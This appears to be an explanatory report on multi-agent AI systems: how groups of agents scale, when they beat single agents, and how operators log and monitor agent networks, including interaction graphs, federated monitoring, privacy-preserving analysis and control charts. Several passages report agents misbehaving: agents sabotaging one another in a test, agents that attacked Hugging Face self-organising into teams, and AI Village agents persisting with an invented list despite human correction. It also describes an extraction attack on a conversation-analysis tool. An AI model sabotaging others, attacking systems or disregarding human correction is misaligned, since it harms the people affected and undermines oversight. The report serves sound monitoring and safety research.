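According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Economists describe such diminishing returns with a parameter, λ, that measures how well people can divide a task. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has applied it to agents. If N agents work on a task, then

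speed-up = N^λ.

A group of 100 agents finishes 100 times as fast as one agent when λ is 1, and no faster when λ is 0. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, close to economists' estimates for people. N agents use N^(1−λ) times as many agent-hours as one agent would.

| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Total work at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 | Total work at λ = 0.7 |
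|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

Operators can estimate λ by timing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score. In Zhan and colleagues' pandoc experiment, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check, and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents took about a third of the time, which gives λ = ln 3 / ln 16, or 0.4. This estimate is rough because each group could have reached 30% at any time in the half hour before its check, and it comes from only one program.

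The formula also becomes unreliable for very large groups because it has no upper limit. If 5% of a task has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent, so the 25-fold speed-up in the table for 100 agents would be impossible.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had taken a few days to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that solving the problem required so many agents. He thought that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried because such runs are very expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the result to the use of a group and most of it to the strength of the unreleased model.

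Ord's values of λ suggest that 10,000 agents would finish three to five times as fast as 1,000. If the run took three days, a single agent would have needed between 300 days and about five years. This assumes that a single agent would eventually succeed, which OpenAI has not shown. Speed alone can determine whether a result arrives in time to matter, so a forecast of what a network could do in a week should include gains in speed, even though they are not evidence of a new kind of ability.

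### Reliability

A group can be more reliable than one agent if its members make different mistakes and can recognise or outvote them. Suppose each of nine agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 73% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if all nine always give the same answer. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote with independent errors lowers accuracy to 27%.

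Copies of one model often behave alike, which limits how much a group gains over a single agent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to build a game together, and 18 out of 30 gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents that shared a queue for computing jobs flooded it, and one run had 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. Testers who estimate a group's reliability from one agent's error rate therefore need to measure how often the agents fail together.

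There is some evidence that communication improves reliability. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team reached the target on an optimisation problem in all 20 runs, while a single agent reached it in 16 of 20. If the two were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time. Their median search times were almost the same, but the single agent's times varied more.

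*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that one team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. If each task were a coin toss, the team would win at least 8 of them 19% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. Teams of two to nine agents won 48 of 65 comparisons, which is more convincing, although the comparisons reuse the same tasks.

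In the same experiments, a team's result could vary greatly from run to run. One team of 100 agents did much worse than smaller teams on a geophysics task. Beyond a certain team size, adding another team generally worked better than adding members to an existing one. Using several small teams can prevent them all from making the same errors, which helps as long as someone can tell which team has the best answer.

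### Tasks that no single agent completes

The simplest way for a group of agents to do something new is to combine its members' access. For example, a firm might let one agent register suppliers and another pay them. Together, the two agents can register an invented supplier and pay it, which neither could do alone. But a single agent with both permissions could do the same, so the new ability does not require any special skill at working together.

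*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks of this kind in a role-playing game. Miners, smiths and other agents have different skills, and none has all the skills or materials a task requires. The best of four models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks. Shu and colleagues note that less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success, but this average counts every failed task as zero. In the tasks it completed, about 62% of actions contributed. The benchmark is a useful test of cooperation, but it can't show whether a group would beat one agent with all the skills.

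Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, made a fairer comparison. They ran copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Agents in a team had no fixed roles and shared findings through a common folder. Teams of five completed 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

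For two games, SB26 and LP85, the researchers also gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions, so all three arrangements had the same total action budget.

| Arrangement | Completed SB26 | Completed LP85 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with five times the usual budget | 0% | At most 10% |
| Best of five independent agents | About 8% | 0% |
| Five communicating agents | 15% | 65% |

The SB26 result could easily be luck. The team completed the game in 3 of 20 attempts, and a team no better than five independent agents would do at least that well about 20% of the time. The LP85 result is much stronger evidence that the team outperforms independent agents. The team completed that game in 13 of 20 attempts, while single agents with the usual budget failed in all 64. The 95% upper confidence bound on a single agent's success rate is therefore 4.6%, and even at that rate, five independent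 agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

LP85 is therefore a good example of a collective capability, with two qualifications. Park and colleagues chose these two games because communication had already helped on them. They also equalised actions, not tokens, and the game does not count reasoning as an action. Across all 25 games, teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. However, independent agents in groups of the same size never reached the team's final score at any token budget tested.

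In another experiment, agents built on one another's work to pack irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to help much. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version from scratch and tried more orientations of each piece. A third also counted contact with the walls. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the previous record.

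The researchers compared the best of 20 runs by teams of three with the best of 60 runs by single agents, so both sides had the same total working time. In a separate experiment, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits. They reduced it to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160 and the best known human solution was 2,461. Comparisons of record scores depend on a few exceptional runs and do not show how often a team would do better.

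Communication did not always help. When the five agents on LP85 and SB26 had to split one agent's usual budget, they did worse than a single agent using all of it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, two communicating agents did no better than the best of two independent ones. Park and colleagues suggest that agents on such tasks often can't tell which partial solution is best. In the games and the packing task, every agent can see from a completed level or a score whether an idea has worked.

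### Predicting whether a group will help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for rules that predict whether a group will do better than one agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, meaning the way in which the agents connect. There were five architectures:

- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
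- Decentralized agents debate with one another and seek agreement.
- In a centralized group, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, and its other agents can also exchange messages.

The table shows the best and worst results for groups on each benchmark, relative to a single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
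|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | About +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | About −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

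Financial analysis suits a group because one agent can read company filings while others study news and operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. Centralized groups added unnecessary subtasks, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all six benchmarks, using a group had an average effect of −0.3%, even though some gains and losses were large.

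Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when z is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. A strong agent has fewer failures for a group to fix, while the cost of coordination remains.

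The threshold is only a rough guide. The 95% interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. When the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark, they downgraded the relationship behind the threshold from a confirmed effect to a tendency. Their results also include exceptions. Decentralized groups outperformed a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Centralized groups did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was only 34.4%.

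The full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations that the researchers had held back from fitting. A simpler model, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little to score predictions. They were more useful for choosing an architecture. The full model identified the best one for 87% of held-back combinations, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone. The full model predicted scores on an entirely new benchmark much less accurately.

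Another result is that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how much more often the groups failed. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent groups failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.2. Checking by an orchestrator still seems useful, but the larger figures exaggerate its effect on final results.

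The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues state that they matched total tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralized groups, although the two had almost the same success rate. This implies that the centralized groups used about three times as many tokens. If so, part of the gain in financial analysis may come from a larger budget, and the losses in planning look even worse.

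Other experiments also failed to find a benefit from groups. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. All the agents used the same small, 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers spent the same number of model calls improving the prompts for the team as for the single agent. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team used 1.8 times as many calls during the test, and the planner and critic almost never changed what the executor did.

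The two differed by only two tasks, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 7. The result also comes from one small model in fixed roles, so it does not rule out benefits for stronger models that can organise themselves. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites a paper by Tran and Kiela whose title states that single agents outperform groups with equal thinking budgets on multi-hop reasoning (answering questions by linking several facts). *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, those who propose a group bear the burden of proof.

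*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why groups of agents do badly. Across six common multi-agent designs, agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, mostly by repeating work that had already failed. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to their recipients. Agents that had just taken over a subtask made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps as they did later, because they lacked background information.

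Differences in token budget may explain much of the disagreement between these findings and Park and colleagues' results. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, independent agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues' average budget for an entire attempt was 4,800 tokens, about 1% of that. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a group that must divide a few thousand tokens may have few left for the task after its members read one another's messages.

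The design of the group also matters. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the group more than tripled the turns. With the design in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), eight agents took only 5.4 times as many turns as one, an exponent of about 0.8, because agents could look up what others had found and so repeated less searching. An operator can't rely on a general rule for how many agents are too many, and will learn more from testing two or three group sizes on a sample of the actual work.

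### Coordination in newer models

Estimates of a group's abilities can also become outdated because newer models work together better. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four know favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts of its own that together favour the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

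When a single agent had all the facts, nearly every model scored close to 100%. The groups therefore failed at sharing or weighing information, not at understanding it. Dividing the information among agents made the task harder even for Mythos 5, which did better alone with all the facts than in a group.

Anthropic saw less steady improvement when it asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them into the main version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked extensively on shared files. All the games were still bad, so better coordination alone was not enough to produce a good game.

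The agents also became better at dealing with unreliable or competing agents. When one of four sources lied to an agent choosing routes, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. In another experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, and they began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce. Most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended.

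Deliberate training may explain some of the recent progress at other companies. Brown said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves into teams without being instructed to. The newest models that Kim and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the average of −0.3% they reported may be too pessimistic for current systems. Operators have good reason to repeat their comparisons whenever they change models, even if the new model is only slightly better when it works alone.

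### Could general intelligence first appear in a group?

Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that researchers should take seriously the possibility that a group of agents with different skills and tools will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single agent does. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Safety tests that examine one model at a time would miss AGI that emerged this way.

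The experiments support part of this idea. LP85 shows that copies of a model can together do something that one copy apparently cannot, even when that copy gets as many actions as the whole group. Groups can also combine permissions and information that no single member has in full, and their coordination is improving. An outside observer could therefore see a new ability in a network before any developer has seen it in a single agent.

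But generality requires gains on a wide range of tasks, and so far the gains have been narrow. Teams of five in Park and colleagues' experiments completed only 4 of the 25 games even once. In Kim and colleagues' tests, groups did much better on one benchmark, much worse on another and about the same or somewhat worse on most of the rest. A better model has brought broader improvements. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the games that most of their teams failed to complete. Brown also gives the model most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result.

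Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, but the hypothesis concerns agents with complementary skills. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of different models on web research. Centralized mixtures scored an average of 12.6 points lower than groups of only the stronger model, while decentralized mixtures scored 2 points higher. This is evidence against the idea that mixing models automatically improves performance, but the models differed mainly in general ability. A group of specialists with different training and tools might do better.

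Present evidence suggests that groups of agents are more likely to gain particular abilities early than to reach general intelligence well before the best single agent. A convincing test of the hypothesis would compare a group of specialists with the strongest single model on tasks from many fields, giving both the same total budget, tools and information. The group would have to succeed in most of those fields while the single agent failed, and none of the experiments discussed here comes close to showing that.

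## Choosing what to record and who can see it

Operators who want to notice a new ability in ordinary work need records of that work. They have to start keeping those records before anything changes, because they can't work out later which agent read which file if nobody logged it.

### What the records need to contain

A rise in success is hard to interpret without a record of what else changed. Tomašev and colleagues recommend standard logs that cover agents' prompts, tool calls and outputs, and the state of their surroundings. The table lists the main records and the errors each helps prevent.

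| Record | Details to keep | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Task, result, who judged it, tokens, running time and human help | Taking the effect of a larger budget for a new ability |
| Versions | Model checkpoint, harness, instructions, tools, permissions and any model that manages memory | Crediting the model with an improvement in its harness |
| Agent identities | An identifier for each running copy, the agent that started it and its owner | Treating 50 copies as one agent, or one owner's 50 agents as independent |
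| Messages | Sender, recipients, time and content | Missing a technique that agents pass to one another |
| Shared files | Every write and every read, with the file's version | Missing influence between agents that never exchange messages |
| Tool use | Tool, inputs, result and what changed outside the agent | Accepting an agent's claim that it did something |

File reads are easy to leave out of a log, because ordinary software seldom changes its behaviour after reading a note. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although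 people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The mistake spread partly through the file, so a log of messages alone would have missed much of it. A record of which agent created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake.

Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what each agent inferred from the information it received. An investigator could then find the step at which agents began treating a guess as fact.

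### From separate logs to an interaction graph

An interaction graph has a point for each running agent and an arrow from one agent to another when the first affects the second. To build one, an analyst gives every agent, message and file version an identifier, then matches each read with the write that produced the version read. Each match becomes an arrow from writer to reader, labelled with the time and channel. The arrow for a message runs from sender to recipient, and the arrow for a shared tool such as a calendar runs from the agent that changed an entry to the agent that acted on it. The analyst then adds up the arrows over a period, such as a week.

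Suppose a firm has five agents, one each for orders, stock, invoices, email and reports. Each writes 12 notes a week to a shared folder and reads 12 notes by the others. In the first week, every agent reads three notes by each of the other four. In the second week, the orders, stock, invoices and email agents each read nine notes by the reports agent and one by each of the other three.

| Agent | Notes written each week | Notes read each week | Reads of its notes, week 1 | Reads of its notes, week 2 |
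|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Stock | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Invoices | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Email | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Reports | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

If the logs identify notes only by number, every agent's log shows 12 writes and 12 reads in each week. The analyst can see the change only by matching each read to the note's author. The share of all reads that went to the reports agent's notes rose from 20% to 60%, which makes that agent a hub.

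A hub is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that any agent has gained an ability. The reports agent may have found a technique worth copying, or a manager may have told the other agents to check its price list. The arrows show only contact, and an agent can read a note without using it. To test for influence, the analyst can rerun some tasks with and without the note, at the same budget, and compare the results.

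Each arrow in the graph needs a record of both the write and the read, so missing records quickly degrade the graph. If an operator keeps a random 10% of writes and, independently, 10% of reads, only about 1% of the arrows remain. Keeping every record for a few complete groups of agents preserves far more of the structure.

Tomašev and colleagues propose searching interaction graphs for stable, closely connected sub-networks that could become the core of a more capable system. They note that existing methods come from human social networks and may need extending, since agents can disappear, restart, copy themselves or create sub-agents. A restarted agent may look like a newcomer even if it has kept its predecessor's memory. The proposal is reasonable but untested. A dense cluster could also consist of agents repeating one another's work, so Tomašev and colleagues would also track the hardest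 tasks that groups complete.

### Who can see which records

No party holds all of these records, even for agents that work for well-organised firms.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its own models from many customers, and the exact model version | Other companies' models, and what customers' software does with the answers |
| Cloud or platform operator | Accounts, traffic and transactions across many firms | The purpose of the work, and anything that happens off the platform |
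| Deploying firm | Its own agents' messages, files, tools and results | Other firms' agents, and unannounced changes to rented models |
| Outside researcher | Public networks, published totals and data that companies agree to share | Individual records, and whatever companies leave out |
| Regulator | Documents and answers that it can legally demand from several companies | Most of what happens between inspections |

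The deploying firm is best placed to connect an agent's activity with its results. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, combines activity records from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. A model developer rarely learns whether a customer kept the code. But it may notice the same new technique at a hundred firms in one week, something no single firm could see.

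Platform operators can detect patterns that do not appear in messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms could not communicate directly. They were not language models, but the same problem would arise with pricing agents. A seller's own log would show only sensible reactions to other prices, but a marketplace operator can compare every seller's prices.

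Outside researchers depend on the analyses a company is willing to run for them. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai. The researchers chose the questions, but Anthropic's staff ran the analysis and gave them grouped results, after removing fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking the company's usage policies. The sample covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out agents that businesses run through Anthropic's programming interface (API). The paper is a good source on how people work with a chatbot, but its data can't be used to build an interaction graph.

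Regulators have legal powers that researchers lack, but they observe agents less often than firms do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which suits products that stay the same after release better than agents that change. The companies involved, from the model's provider to the firm that uses the agent, also have unequal information, and national authorities share responsibility for enforcement with the EU's AI Office. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which may not include a given agent. Required incident reports add some information, but only after something has gone wrong.

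### Open networks, shared monitoring and identifiers

On the open internet, no single platform sits between the agents, so no one has the wide view that a platform operator has. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent questions a supplier's agent, which uses a price-comparison tool on a public server. The firm has a record of the first exchange and the supplier has one of the second, but the tool's author may have no record of either. Other agents are increasingly likely to have written such tools. Reid and colleagues cite AISI work in which signs of AI authorship in tools on public servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

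Federated monitoring is a proposal to join these partial views. Each organisation keeps its own logs but uses shared identifiers, so an investigator can match the two sides of an exchange. Each also signs its records cryptographically. The signature shows that the organisation vouches for a record and that nobody has altered it since signing, but not that the record was true. For routine monitoring, the organisations could share totals instead of full logs.

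The value of federated monitoring depends heavily on how many owners take part. If participants run 60% of agents and agents meet at random, the scheme covers both sides of 36% of exchanges, one side of 48% and neither side of 16%. In practice the gaps would not be random, because owners with something to hide have the least reason to join. Federated monitoring therefore looks most practical in a marketplace that can make it a condition of entry. For open networks, Reid and colleagues say that the methods are at an early stage and that who would run them is unsettled.

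Agent identifiers have similar strengths and weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent in a market, including agents created by other agents, an unforgeable cryptographic identifier tied to a verified legal owner. Payment networks already do something more limited. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let Australian merchants and banks recognise when an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

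Outside such networks, no widely trusted body issues identifiers. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. They say the technical standards for agents are mature, but nobody has the authority or funding to provide an equivalent service. People who host their own agents can go without an identifier. Identifiers are also hard to withdraw because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check them. Making identifiers expire quickly helps, but this works poorly for agents that run for months.

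Recording who owns an agent matters as much as recording which agent it is. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. That is roughly 88 agents per owner, so an analyst who treated each agent as independent could mistake one person's project for a popular movement. But permanently linking agents to their owners makes those people's activities easier to follow and gives considerable power to whoever runs the central directory. The version records are still necessary because an identifier doesn't show which model an agent is currently running.

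### Studying use without reading every conversation

Developers hold the largest collections of records, but these contain medical questions, business plans and other private matters. Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to find patterns in conversations without having its staff read them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model extracts a feature of each conversation, such as the user's request, with instructions to leave out personal details.
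2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger language model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

Discarding small groups protects privacy but makes Clio less useful for finding new abilities, which are rare at first. With a minimum of 50 conversations and a sample of 250,000, a group has to include at least one in 5,000 conversations to be kept. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in the sample, and Clio would either discard it or merge it into a larger group.

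Clio's privacy protections also depend on several models working well. Annamalai and colleagues tested a copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public collection. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they added their own conversations to the data and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations. When the attack worked, their answers were almost always right. The model that checks summaries missed major leaks. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the data set was large.

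In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. An outside audit for the pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover the possibility that researchers, or people they know, might add conversations to the data. The objection is fair, but such an attacker might have to add millions of conversations to the live service. The experiment proves that the protections can fail, but it does not establish how likely that is in practice.

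*Urania* (2025) takes a different approach, using differential privacy to limit mathematically how much any one conversation can affect the published results. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 1, including a conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee does not depend on a model recognising private information. The cost is accuracy, because the system has to add random noise, which obscures small groups most. A company could use this method for published statistics and let a few authorised staff look for rare events in the original records.

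### How autonomously agents work in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with agents using privacy-preserving methods. The data come from the API, which covers a wide range of customers, and from Claude Code, which Anthropic can study in more depth. In the longest-running Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could work more autonomously than they do.

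These running times differ from time horizons, such as the METR result of nearly five hours with which Anthropic contrasts them. That result measures how long a task would take a person, and it comes from tests in which nobody interrupts the agent. Running time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same work faster. An operator who sees agents working for longer therefore has to check whether the tasks, the users' habits or the model's speed have changed.

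The newsletter Latent Space reports that about 73% of tool calls in the study appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. Anthropic can only infer these figures from what reaches its models, so it may miss approval steps in customers' own software.

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample is large enough to describe broad trends, but an average of 1.7 sessions per person is too few to show how most individuals' use changed. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it provides little evidence about agents that work mainly with other agents.

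### The cost of keeping and reading records

Recording the full context of every model call takes a lot of space. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents, each of which calls its model 1,000 times a day with an average of 50,000 tokens of context. At four bytes per token, storing every context takes 200 gigabytes a day. Storing a 500-byte entry for each call, with the identifiers, time and versions, takes half a gigabyte a day. The firm could keep the short entries for years and the full text for a few weeks, which would preserve the interaction graph but not the content of older messages.

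Records can also reveal trade secrets. A purchasing agent's instructions may include the highest price the firm will pay, and a federated monitor would hold such details from several competitors. Participants could instead share fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from a text, so that analysts can recognise copies without reading them. But if an agent rewords a technique, the fingerprint changes and analysts would no longer recognise the technique.

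If a firm keeps all its logs, people can't read them all, so they use language models to search and summarise them. These models can leak private information from the logs. In one test that Reid and colleagues cite, models leaked private details in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, despite explicit instructions not to. Using a second model to check the first is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. In a study of more than 350 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

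Operators can measure how much an AI reader misses by adding known events to a copy of the records and counting how many the AI finds. If it finds 45 of 50, its detection rate for such events is probably between about 78% and 97%. This test measures only how well the AI finds the kinds of event someone thought to add, so people still need to read a random sample of the original records.

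## Detecting a sudden change and checking what it is

Even with good records, an operator has to tell a real change from ordinary variation and then find its cause. Factory engineers began solving the first problem nearly a century ago with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and flag values outside its normal range.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. It detects large jumps quickly but can miss a small, lasting shift for a long time, because it tests each reading separately. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so that many in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm.

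The operator first measures something during a normal period, such as the share of tasks that agents complete each hour, to find the baseline mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each new reading x then becomes a deviation y = (x − μ)/σ, and the chart updates two sums, which both start at zero:

U_t = max(0, U_{t−1} + y_t − k)

D_t = max(0, D_{t−1} − y_t − k).

U tracks rises and D tracks falls. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sums, and the chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold h. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, the best value of k is half the shift the operator wants to detect, because it detects that shift soonest among charts with the same rate of false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, k should be 0.5. A common choice for h is 5.

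Suppose a firm's agents attempt about 100 similar tasks an hour and normally complete 40% of them, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After the fourth hour, their success rate rises.

| Hour | Tasks completed | Deviation y | y − 0.5 | Upward sum U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 37% | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 39% | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
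| 5 | 46% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 48% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 43% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 47% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 45% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 49% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 44% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 46% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No reading comes near the Shewhart limit of 55%, but the upward sum passes 5 in hour 12. The sum was last at zero in hour 4, which suggests the change began around then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on routine monitoring, gives a formula for the new level: μ + σk + σU/N, where N is the number of readings since the sum was last at zero. Here it gives 40 + 2.5 + 5 × 5.6/8, or 46%.

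The next table shows the average number of readings each chart takes to raise an alarm, with k at 0.5 and h at 5. The figures come from the textbook chapter, except those for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which come from JMP, a maker of statistical software. Both sources give averages of 465.44 readings between false alarms and 10.38 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

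| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With hourly readings, the cumulative-sum chart gives a false alarm about every 19 days and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 hours. The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, so people often run both.

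Ten hours may be too slow, since in the earlier logistic example a technique spread from 10% to 90% of agents in less than nine hours. Taking a reading every six minutes would not help by itself. Each reading would cover a tenth as many tasks and be about three times as noisy, so the same 5-point rise would be only a third of a standard deviation. With the same settings, the chart would need roughly 95 readings, or nine and a half hours. Faster detection requires more tasks per hour or a measurement that changes more sharply, such as the number of agents that have opened a particular file. iTeh's *Control charts* describes an international standard for cumulative-sum charts that covers such counts as well as measurements.

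### Keeping false alarms manageable

A firm with 200 independent streams of readings, one for each agent, would get about ten false alarms a day. People who have to investigate that many will probably start ignoring them. By a standard approximation, raising h to about 10.3 would bring all 200 streams together back to one false alarm every 19 days, but it would double the time to detect a one-deviation shift to about 21 hours.

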